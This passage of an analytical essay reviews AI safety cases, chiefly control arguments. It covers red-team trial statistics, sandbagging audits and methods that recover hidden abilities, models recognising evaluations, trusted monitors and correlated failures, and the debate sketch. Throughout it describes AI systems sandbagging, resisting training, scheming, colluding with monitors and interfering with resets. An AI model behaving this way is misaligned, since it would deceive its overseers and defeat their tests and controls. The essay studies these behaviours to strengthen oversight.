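Clymer and colleagues rate the practicality of control arguments between "moderate" and "strong" because the assumptions behind capability tests may need further research. They rate the maximum strength of these arguments "strong", as they do for inability arguments, because a developer can show a wide margin of safety. For example, they wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 seemed far from being able to copy its own weights out of the company's computers. They rate scalability "moderate" to "strong" because a red team has some lasting advantages over a system, such as private knowledge of the safeguards and the chance to try again after a failure, but these may not be enough against a superhuman system.

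The ratings for control as a whole are somewhat flattering, because no single control argument gets the best rating on every scale. Clymer and colleagues also rate five specific control arguments. The three rated "strong" on practicality get at most "moderate" on scalability, and the two rated "strong" on scalability are either further from being usable or give less confidence.

They give alignment arguments no overall rating, since the individual arguments differ so much.

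| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arguments as a whole | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Alignment: the system lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Alignment: the system could not plan to fake good behaviour without writing the plan down | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
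| Alignment: systems trained in similar ways have gone on behaving well in new situations | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Alignment: the system's internals show no sign that it is faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Alignment: the system's internals show that it believes its actions are harmless | Moderate | Varies considerably | Strong |

Two of the alignment arguments score at least as well as control on practicality and strength. One depends on tests showing that the system cannot fake good behaviour at all, and the other on tests showing that it cannot plan to do so without writing anything down. Both become less useful as systems improve, for the same reason that inability arguments do. The arguments that could give a developer evidence about a capable system's actual motives need better tools for looking inside models. Arguments based on capability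 tests therefore rate higher than those based on attempts to understand a model, and control arguments rate well largely because they use capability tests.

Control researchers appear to disagree about how much work is left. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that control, unlike alignment, can substantially reduce the risk from dangerous models without technical breakthroughs. Balesni and colleagues, who include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, say that the assumptions behind their safety arguments, including the control argument, need progress on several open research problems. They can both be right. Control may reduce risk substantially even if nobody can say how much risk remains, but a safety case has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

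### What does a clean result prove?

If testers have a system attack its safeguards 300 times, independently, and every attempt fails, they can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its chance of success per attempt. If the true chance were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher chance would make that result even less likely. *R-BED* (2026) gives the general formula for the bound as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts, all of them failed, and *c* is the level of confidence. At 95% confidence, 29 failed attempts are enough for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

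A bound of 1% allows up to about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. A system that succeeds in one of every thousand attempts on average would pass the 300-trial test about three times in four, and would then succeed about ten times in 10,000 attempts.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report how often models get past their safeguards in such tests, calling this success rate a direct measure of how much opportunity remains. Developers should publish the rate, and if it is zero, they should also publish the number of trials.

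#### Catching the system

Real systems would not necessarily get 10,000 attempts. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that, as soon as it catches one of its AI systems making a serious attempt, stops using every copy until it has a new approved safety case. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the developer catches it with probability *c*, the chance that a system succeeds before the developer catches one is *s*/(*s* + *c*).

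If the developer caught 240 of the 300 test attempts and the other 60 failed unnoticed, *c* is 80%. Taking *s* as 1%, the chance of an eventual success is about 1.2%, however many attempts the systems were willing to make. If the developer had caught only 3 of the 300, *c* would be 1% and the chance would be 50%. Both records show no successes in 300 attempts, so readers also need to know how many attempts the developer caught.

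This calculation makes control look much more practical. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe over a deployment window. A developer that catches 80% of attempts could support that figure with about 3,700 clean trials. The annual limit of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues use as an example would require about 37 million clean trials. Real attempts are also not independent, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, because a system that fails unnoticed may learn something for its next attempt. They suggest giving the system a generous number of practice attempts before the testers start counting.

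#### What counts as one attempt

Testers who make 300 attempts are more likely to try 25 versions of each of a dozen ideas than to come up with 300 unrelated attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this repetition. Even if the results within each group are only slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the 300 attempts provide as much evidence as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to over 3%.

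Trials are harder to count when the red team is skilled, because its members learn from each failure and change their approach, as a developer should want them to. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial because each attempt depends on the ones before, so 300 attacks on the safeguards by a company's best team may count as only one. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with different people who don't know what the first team learned.

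A single failed campaign by a good team can still be strong evidence that safeguards are good. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against poor safeguards and 10% of the time against good ones. A failure then cuts the odds that the safeguards are poor by a factor of nine. In Kaur's terms, that is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts would give about whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 times or half as often. If the success rate against good safeguards were 85% instead of 10%, a failure would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

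The developer therefore needs to know how often its red team succeeds when there is something to find. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result. For a control argument, a developer could also give the red team safeguards with a known flaw. If the team misses the flaw, its failure to break the real safeguards is only weak evidence that they work. Even with a very good team, a handful of campaigns cannot show that a risk is as low as one in ten million.

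Kaur also argues that a clean test result puts no limit on what happens in use unless the developer assumes some link between the two. In a control argument, that link consists of claims about proxy tasks, elicitation, the deployment window and the red team. More trials tighten the statistical bound but don't make any of those claims more likely to be true.

### What a margin of safety adds

Safety engineers have long distrusted arguments that rest on a failure to find problems. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI tend to present a system as safe because the developer could not find anything wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a red team's failure to find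 risks does not mean the risks are low, especially if the team had limited access or resources.

A margin of safety partly answers this objection because the margin depends on how the attempts failed. Imagine that getting an unconfirmed payment through the bank's system takes four steps. One assistant fails at the first step in all 300 attempts, while another completes three steps each time and fails at the last. Both have the same 1% upper bound on their success rate, but a slightly better version of the second assistant might succeed regularly. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the margin by testing systems on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it.

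Testing the steps separately can also give much stronger statistical evidence. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse a task with four steps that a system must complete in order. Testers start the system at the beginning of each step ten times, and all forty attempts fail. If the system had a 9% chance of success at every step, this would happen only about 2% of the time. At 9% per step, the chance of completing all four in a row is about 1 in 15,000. Using a slightly stricter calculation, the researchers show that forty failures are enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that the total chance of success over 169 full attempts is below 1%. Testers who ran only full attempts would need roughly 60,000 failures, with no successes, to support the same claim.

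That result assumes that every failure sends the system back to the start. If the system keeps the steps it has completed, it needs only one success at each, and the same forty failures cover just ten attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. So the developer has to know how much progress the system loses when an attempt fails, which depends on the safeguards and the setting as much as on the model. The developer also has to assume that the system's chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than it was in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the tests do not check this assumption.

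Another way to measure near misses is to ask a model the same thing many times. Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but models in use answer billions a day, and a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if it is asked a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these small probabilities and found that the largest ones grow regularly as the number of queries increases, which let them forecast the worst cases in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses the statistics of extreme events to predict the worst results on queries that testers have not tried.

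These forecasts give a developer more information than tests that found no failures. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, and their experiments on misuse involve attackers who do not adapt. A control argument assumes a system that is looking for the best strategy, so it could search for the cases that the sample left out. The method is therefore better suited to showing that a safety margin is too small than to proving that it is large enough.

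The margin needed depends on what could change during the deployment window. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a margin that covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, plus further training with over 10% of the original training's computing power. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. The margin also has to cover any ability that the tests failed to draw out, which is harder to quantify.

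In an inability argument, the safety margin shrinks whenever the model improves, and the developer can do little about it except hold the model back. With a control argument, the developer can widen the margin again by strengthening the safeguards, but then has to test the new ones because the safeguards that passed earlier tests were different.

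## Can developers establish what a model is unable to do?

A control argument assumes that the ability testers measure is close to the model's real ability. If the bank's assistant stops at the last step of the payment system during tests but could complete it, there is no margin of safety, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the mistake.

Researchers have tested this assumption by building models with hidden abilities and seeing whether other people could find them. Their results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a hidden ability is often easy to bring out, at least on tasks that people can demonstrate, but that it is much harder to tell whether a model has one.

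### Why training may not bring out an ability

Besides asking a model to try its best, testers can use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to copy worked examples of a task. Control arguments use this method, and Clymer and colleagues call it the gold standard for inability arguments. But they also give four reasons why a model might have an ability that this training fails to bring out.

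The examples might show a different method from the one that suits the model. A clerk makes a payment by clicking through menus, but an AI assistant might do better by writing a short program. If the assistant is bad at using menus, the bank has learned little about whether it could make payments by writing programs. This problem could get worse. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* points out that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, which would make it hard to produce examples for them to imitate.

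The training might also go wrong, as machine learning often does when the settings are badly chosen. Testers can check for this by running the same training on a model they expect to improve. Jang and colleagues did this in their work on exploration hacking. Their unmodified model improved, so broken training could not explain why the modified ones did not.

Fine-tuning may fail to show what a model can do if the training examples are too few or too narrow. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that other people could do with it. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. One of the six most urgent was to use biology data that more closely resembled a test. OpenAI adopted nine of the 17, and METR thought it had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

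Finally, an advanced enough system might deliberately resist the training. Of the four problems, only this one depends on the model's intentions. Even if a developer could know that its model was honest, it would still have to rule out the other three.

Clymer and colleagues wanted more research on when supervised fine-tuning works. Much of the research since then has been about deliberate underperformance, so developers now know more about resistance to fine-tuning than about the effects of unsuitable training examples.

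### An audit for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, and a password restored their full performance, proving they had the ability. The other three were benign, although the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers without knowing which models were which.

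The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, in this case to detect signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three benign models. One of the benign models was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found this model's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

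The blue team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. It fine-tuned them on a single correct answer from a stronger model and looked for a jump in performance. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get right on average.

After the contest, the researchers found that training on a single example also raised the other sandbagger's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where it was holding back. The blue team had not had time to set up training for tasks that involved using software tools, as this one did. A developer with a release date could easily miss a hidden ability for the same reason.

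The main difficulty was telling recovered ability apart from ordinary improvement. Training on one example raised a benign model's score on a graduate-level science test by 10 points, and raised the reference model's score on a reasoning test by the same amount. Even the 35-point jump was misleading, because the password raised that model's score by only 13 points.

For a safety case, measuring what models can do matters more than identifying which ones are sandbagging. If one example raises every model's score, a developer can use the higher scores without deciding which models were sandbagging. The false alarms that ruined the audit would only make a control argument more cautious. But if training raises no scores, the model may have no further ability, or the training may have failed to draw out an ability it was hiding. A reliable way to detect sandbagging would help the developer tell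 which is true.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train their models on the test task to remove any sandbagging. They caution that their success with this method may not extend to other cases, because they built both sandbaggers from the same Llama model and used tests with clear right answers. Training may also restore full performance more easily in a model that someone has trained to underperform than in one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

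#### Methods of detection

Some detection methods looked better in early experiments than in the audit. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to models' parameters. Noise should make a model worse, but it sometimes improved the sandbagging models, and the researchers reported that this consistently distinguished them from other models. Jang and colleagues saw a similar temporary improvement in their own models. But when Taylor and colleagues tried a related technique after their contest, the results were ambiguous and included false alarms.

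Probes have a similar record. In the audit, they correctly indicated deception across many tasks in the sandbagging model that the blue team missed. The blue team did not act on this because the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and nobody could be sure what they were measuring. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probe performance varies between models and that probes generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another. A developer would therefore have to validate a probe on the model being tested, which would require known examples of that model sandbagging.

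### What brings a hidden ability back?

In the audit, the example answers came from a stronger model, which a developer testing the most capable model in the world doesn't have. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained gpt-oss-120b to sandbag on olympiad mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. A blue team then tried to recover its performance using much less capable models and ten answers it knew were correct. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare for them. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* gives the following results.

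| What the blue team did | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuned on answers from the weaker Llama 3.1-8B | As low as 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuned on ten answers known to be correct | 83–99% |
| Used reinforcement learning alone | Usually little or nothing |
| Fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers, then used reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
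| Did both with Llama 3.1-8B, when the sandbagger could recognise training | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. When a weaker model decided the rewards, the sandbagging model learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing. When the rewards depended on the ten verified answers, it rarely gave a correct answer, so there was little to reward. Fine-tuning solved both problems by getting the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

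Jang and colleagues found the same contrast. Besides their coding model, they built one that underperformed on biology questions during tests. Reinforcement learning made its answers worse in that setting, even though the training rewarded correct ones. Ten steps of supervised fine-tuning then raised its accuracy from 80% to 98%. But resisting reinforcement learning took special preparation. When the researchers merely instructed an ordinary model to underperform at coding, it regained much of its performance within 150 steps.

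Testers can also bring out abilities without training, by changing a model's internal activity while it answers. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built 48 sandbagging versions of three small models and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. Changing activity in a single layer restored at least 70% of the lost performance in 28 of 33 versions, and the median recovery across the 33 was 96%. The method failed on all of the other 15 versions, which used a different kind of lock, but a second method restored full performance.

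A tester who used only the first method would have seen no improvement in 15 models, and might have concluded that they had no hidden abilities. Trying several methods makes this mistake less likely, but the tester can't know whether the next method would have worked. Both methods here also require some knowledge of what unlocks the model, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether testers can manage without an honest run of the model to copy from.

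### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and recent models have a good deal of it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with UK AISI staff to measure it in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked the models which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

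The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the company's earlier ones, so models released since then are probably better still. The scores also depended on how the question was worded, so measuring evaluation awareness is itself an elicitation problem. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, and using the same set for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

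Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without prompting. That assumes the models answer honestly, which neither this team nor earlier researchers have tested. A model that hid its ability to recognise tests would look like one that lacked it, and a developer might then trust its other results too much.

Developers can also check whether a model mentions being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 20% of the time early in training and 80% by the end. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. These figures are lower limits on how often the models recognised a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Models that do not reason before answering mention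 tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly show that they are unaware of being tested.

Other experiments show that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, and models behaved differently in situations relevant to safety. This is a serious problem for alignment arguments, which depend on good behaviour in tests being evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It is less clear how much it matters for control arguments, and this was one of the first things readers disputed about Anthropic's control sketch.

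### Do the tests have to look real?

Grosse's control sketch of 2024 describes a test in which a red team has a model attack its safeguards in simulated situations. Grosse assumed that the developer could generate situations the model could not distinguish from real use, so that the model could never be highly confident that a high-stakes situation was real. This version of the control argument depended on unfinished research. Grosse wrote that it seemed very difficult to simulate a wide enough variety of situations, and that generating realistic ones automatically was a challenging research problem.

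In the online discussion *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, one reader gave the example of a user who asks a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on number theory. The model could infer that the request was real because writing a textbook for a test would be so expensive. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research added that a model could reach the same conclusion from the ratio of real requests to tests. If a developer ran 10,000 tests and the model then handled ten million real requests, any given request would have a 99.9% chance of being real, even if the tests looked exactly like real requests.

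Shlegeris's main objection was that a control argument of this kind doesn't need realistic tests. The red team is trying to get the model to attack, so it doesn't matter if the model knows the situation is fake. Attacking only has to be at least as easy in the tests as in real situations, with just as many good opportunities. Someone defended Grosse's assumption as a precaution against sandbagging, since a model that recognised the test could hold back when attacking and make the safeguards look better than they are. The answer was that the red team has to tell the model to attack anyway, so the developer must find some other way to deal with sandbagging. The reader with the textbook example later accepted that realistic tests are unnecessary if a trusted monitor checks the model's actions, but still thought they were necessary if the monitor might be untrustworthy.

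I would summarise the exchange as a win for Shlegeris, but it comes at a price.

Without the realism assumption, developers don't need a method for simulating real use, but their argument depends entirely on getting the model to attack as well as it can.

Another participant in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* suggested reducing that dependence by requiring safeguards to hold against the best adversary the developer can put together, which for now means people working with a model. Where the model is weak or deliberately underperforms, a person can make up for it. In the extreme case, a person could read every task, think for hours and write the response in the model's place. This would be slow and expensive, but the model could not spoil the test by sandbagging. The substitution is least convincing for skills in which models already outperform people, and the participant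 expected elicitation to matter once models were much better than people at most tasks.

### Abilities gained after the tests

Even an accurate measurement goes out of date. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot develop biological weapons when tested, but later works out the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. People can also make a model more capable without changing it. Prompting models to reason step by step has greatly improved their performance, and so has better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for any task before the rest of the world does.

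Control arguments have an advantage here over inability arguments because they already require the developer to keep the model's weights secure. Outsiders therefore can't retrain the model in private, and the developer can withdraw it if someone discovers a better way to use it. The developer also decides whether the model keeps learning from its conversations.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it, but such a forecast is only as reliable as the test scores it extrapolates. If every model in the series has underperformed by a similar amount, the forecast will be too low. If only the newest models deliberately underperform, progress will appear to slow just as the tests become unreliable.

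### Does control depend on the same research as debate?

Jang and colleagues warn that exploration hacking could undermine both tests for dangerous capabilities and safety cases based on debate. A developer that relied on reinforcement learning alone to measure a model's abilities would therefore need much the same exploration guarantee that Buhl and colleagues lack.

Supervised fine-tuning weakens this parallel because testers give the model examples of the behaviour instead of waiting for the model to try it. In the work by Taylor, Ryd and Jang and their colleagues, training on correct examples restored performance, sometimes after other methods had failed. Debate training has no ready supply of such examples.

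Control tests also have clearer results. Testers can check whether a payment went through, so the assistant cannot earn a reward by persuading a weak supervisor that it did. This removes one of the two reasons reinforcement learning failed for Ryd and colleagues, but the assistant could still avoid trying anything that would work.

Their most worrying result was that recovery on mathematics fell from 88% to 36% when the sandbagger could recognise training, because it could answer correctly in training and sandbag again afterwards. This is also less serious for a control argument than it first appears, because a model that earns rewards for correct answers has shown its trainers that it can produce them. A developer who recorded its scores during training would see the ability, and would be misled only by trusting a separate, later test. Those scores can't support an alignment argument in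 the same way, because it needs the good behaviour to continue in deployment. Buhl and colleagues' plan to keep training the agent throughout deployment may help, because it leaves the agent less difference between training and deployment to notice.

The parallel is closest when the task is to defeat the safeguards, because the testers have no successful attacks for the model to copy. Training on related skills may not be enough, since Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not reliably bring out an ability that a model was selectively hiding. The bank could train its assistant thoroughly on ordinary payments and still not bring out a hidden ability to get around the block. It could also deliberately weaken the block, record some successful attacks and train the assistant on those, but it would then have to argue that the skill carries over to the real block. Otherwise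 it has to use reinforcement learning, which makes exploration hacking a threat again.

Exploration also becomes necessary again as models surpass the people and models that provide examples. When Ryd and colleagues used answers from the weaker supervisor, fine-tuning alone recovered as little as 40% of the sandbagging model's performance in mathematics, and they needed reinforcement learning to recover the rest. The combination worked on short problems that the model solved in a single step, but a long attack would give the model many more chances to underperform deliberately in ways that look like genuine mistakes.

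A wide safety margin can cover some hidden ability if the developer knows roughly how much is hidden. Researchers could calculate recovery rates of 88% or 96% only because they had built the sandbagging models and knew what each could do at its best. A developer testing a new model can't calculate this rate, so it has to assume that its methods work about as well on that model as they did on the ones built to sandbag. None of these experiments tested that assumption on a model that had started sandbagging without being trained or instructed to.

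## Does a control argument need a model that can be trusted?

So far the bank has protected itself with a rule that blocks any payment the customer has not confirmed. The rule is ordinary software, so the bank did not have to consider whether it would collude with the assistant. Now suppose the bank wants the assistant to write code for the payment system. No simple rule separates harmful code from harmless code, and the assistant writes far more code than the bank's engineers can read, so the bank has a second model check the work. Its control argument now includes a claim about how a model is disposed to behave, and developers use control arguments largely to avoid such claims.

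### The assumption about the monitor

Clymer and colleagues discuss an arrangement like this, in which one model does the work and another monitors it. They make their usual worst-case assumption about the working model and its users, but assume that the monitor is reliable. The developer has to justify that second assumption with an alignment argument. More generally, they propose that the developer use alignment evidence to estimate how likely each combination of models is to misbehave, and then test what the misbehaving models could achieve.

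The estimated risk can depend heavily on how confident a developer is that the monitor is honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack would succeed 0.1% of the time against an honest monitor and 50% of the time if the monitor helped. A developer who is 98% sure that the monitor is honest would estimate the chance of success at 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 1.1%. Over 90% of that comes from the 2% chance that the monitor would help. Stronger safeguards around an honest monitor would hardly change the total, but raising confidence in the monitor's honesty to 99.8% would reduce it to about 0.2%.

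A developer can also do without such a monitor by isolating the system, so that it can affect the world only through a few channels that people watch closely. Clymer and colleagues rate isolation "strong" on practicality and maximum strength, but they think an isolated system could not automate half of all cognitive work, because most of that work involves dealing with the outside world. People could instead check the system's actions themselves, though Balesni and colleagues warn that reviewing every action could be too expensive to be practical. So a control argument does not strictly need a trusted model, but a developer who avoids one will get less work out of the system.

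### When is a weaker model good enough?

A reliable monitor must recognise harmful actions and report them honestly. Control tests measure recognition directly, because the red team attacks with the monitor in place. Honesty is harder to test, but a developer may be able to support it with an inability argument. To betray the developer on purpose, a monitor would have to realise that its overseers stand in the way of some goal, then work out that it should bide its time, evade them or change their minds. Balesni and colleagues call this scheming reasoning. A monitor that cannot reason this way cannot plan a betrayal, though it may still make mistakes.

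Clymer and colleagues class the same evidence as an alignment argument, specifically the argument that the system lacks the abilities it would need to fake good behaviour. In their terms, the monitor therefore needs an alignment argument, but that argument can rely on capability tests instead of unfinished research into a model's motives.

These tests have the usual weakness that the monitor might be sandbagging. Balesni and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes rule out sandbagging by showing that a model cannot scheme, but note that this is circular when the test is about scheming itself. The developer has to train the monitor to do its best instead. This should be easier than it is for the working model, because a stronger model is available to provide examples. The developer also needs separate evidence that nobody has tampered with the monitor's training, since a person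 could train a model to misbehave in ways it could never have planned itself.

Google DeepMind's case that one of its models is unable to scheme shows how hard it is to finish such an argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that reviewers found new concerns that materially affected the case's scope and its usefulness for decisions.

#### What happens as the gap grows

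Balesni and colleagues describe an invented company that wants to use an AI agent to prepare training data for other models. Its first monitor is a weaker model that failed tests of its ability to reason about scheming, so the company counts it as trusted. The red team shows that this monitor often misses subtle harm. The company replaces it with a monitor built on the same model as the agent, which is much better at recognising harm but is capable of scheming. The company therefore has to assume that the new monitor might help the agent, so it lets the red team control both models. The red team defeats the safeguards again.

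The weaker monitor failed because a model's ability to scheme depends only on that model, while its ability to catch an agent also depends on how capable the agent is. As agents improve, the best monitor that a developer can trust because it can't scheme stays about as capable as before, so the gap between them grows. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier research that measured such gaps with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. In that research, chains of weaker overseers could succeed under some conditions, but success rates fell below 52% when the system being overseen was 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer.

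Developers can trust slightly more capable models if they restrict how those models are used. Some models may be able to scheme only if they can write out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues allow an inability argument to cover a particular setting, so a developer could trust such a model as long as it had to answer immediately, though this would probably make it a worse monitor. In late 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought frontier models were on the verge of being able to scheme, and Jang and colleagues have since found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back in training. A developer who wants to use one of the best current models as a monitor will therefore struggle to argue that it is unable to scheme.

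### Will two checks fail together?

A developer whose monitor is not good enough might add another. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of bad actions. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action only 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they miss exactly the same actions, the second monitor adds nothing, and the pair still misses 1 in 100.

Most real pairs fall in between. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) shows that the joint miss rate, the rate at which both checks miss the same bad action, rises linearly with the correlation between their failures. If each check misses a fraction *p* of bad actions and the correlation is ρ, the joint rate is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, the two checks together miss about 1 bad action in 900, eleven times as many as independent checks would.

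The more layers of protection there are, the more it matters whether their failures are correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

#### How similar are models' mistakes?

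Researchers have found that these correlations are high in models that answer questions or judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

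*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

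AI judges can also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this bias even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model correct more often than it did a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. So a developer who picks the most capable monitor may get one that shares many of the agent's blind spots.

These studies are about honest mistakes on questions with known answers, and none measured how often models would deliberately cover for each other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats the evidence from judging as indicative for auditing, but not established.

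#### What would make checks fail at once?

Clymer and colleagues list several general reasons why monitors might fail together. Similar training data can give monitors similar blind spots, a single input can disrupt several models at once, or someone may have tampered with all of them. The agent may find a strategy that works against every monitor. The models may also all be waiting for the same opportunity to misbehave.

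Clymer and colleagues hope that developers can deal with every cause except the last by testing, restricting users and improving security. For example, they suggest training monitors on different data, then checking that their mistakes have become less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives reason to expect that some of these attempts will fail, but a developer would at least find out. Ruling out the last cause requires an alignment argument, because models that are waiting for an opportunity may show no sign of it beforehand.

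A control argument does not have to assume that two checks fail independently if the red team attacks both at once and counts how often both miss. This also allows for an agent that looks for their shared blind spots instead of acting at random. But showing with 95% confidence that both checks miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks takes about 30,000 independent attacks, none of which gets past both. Testing each check separately to the 1% level takes only about 300 attacks per check, a fiftieth of the work in total, but multiplying the two results to get 1 in 10,000 relies on the untested assumption that the checks fail independently.

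### The control measures inside the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues present their debate sketch as an alignment argument, but its agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, which developers reset after every paper. A second copy of the system advises researchers directly, but it cannot run code, and developers log and monitor its conversations.

The sketch depends on these restrictions because it works only if a few errors are tolerable, and an agent with internet access could cause a disaster with a single bad action. The resets are meant to stop small errors in separate runs from adding up to something serious. In effect, control measures create the low-stakes setting that the alignment argument requires.

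Resets and retraining also rely on the assumptions of a control argument. Buhl and colleagues worry that the agent might interfere with the resets or disable its own retraining. They also suggest that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the runs use the same underlying system. A developer would have to show that the agent could not do these things, which means testing its abilities and trusting that the tests have revealed them fully.

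Buhl and colleagues say that treating every error as a worst case gives their argument a "control" flavour. The model that imitates the judges has much the same role as a trusted monitor. They propose an inability argument for this model, but leave open whether it would work if the model were sufficiently capable. If it did not, they hope the measures against scheming in the rest of their sketch would cover this model too. Those measures depend on evidence that is still missing, such as exploration guarantees.

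Correlated failures matter here too. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the same model checks it in several debates, and the paper has to pass every one. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But all five involve the same model and the same imitation of human judgement, so a paper that exploits a flaw in the judge could pass them all. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the dangerous papers are those the judges would very reliably miss.

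They call it debatable whether their sketch counts as control, alignment or both, but its control measures and its debate training deal with different dangers. Isolation makes it harder for the agent to escape. Debate training is meant to prevent the agent from faking a result, which isolation cannot do because the paper reporting that result is supposed to leave the data centre.

### Combining the two arguments

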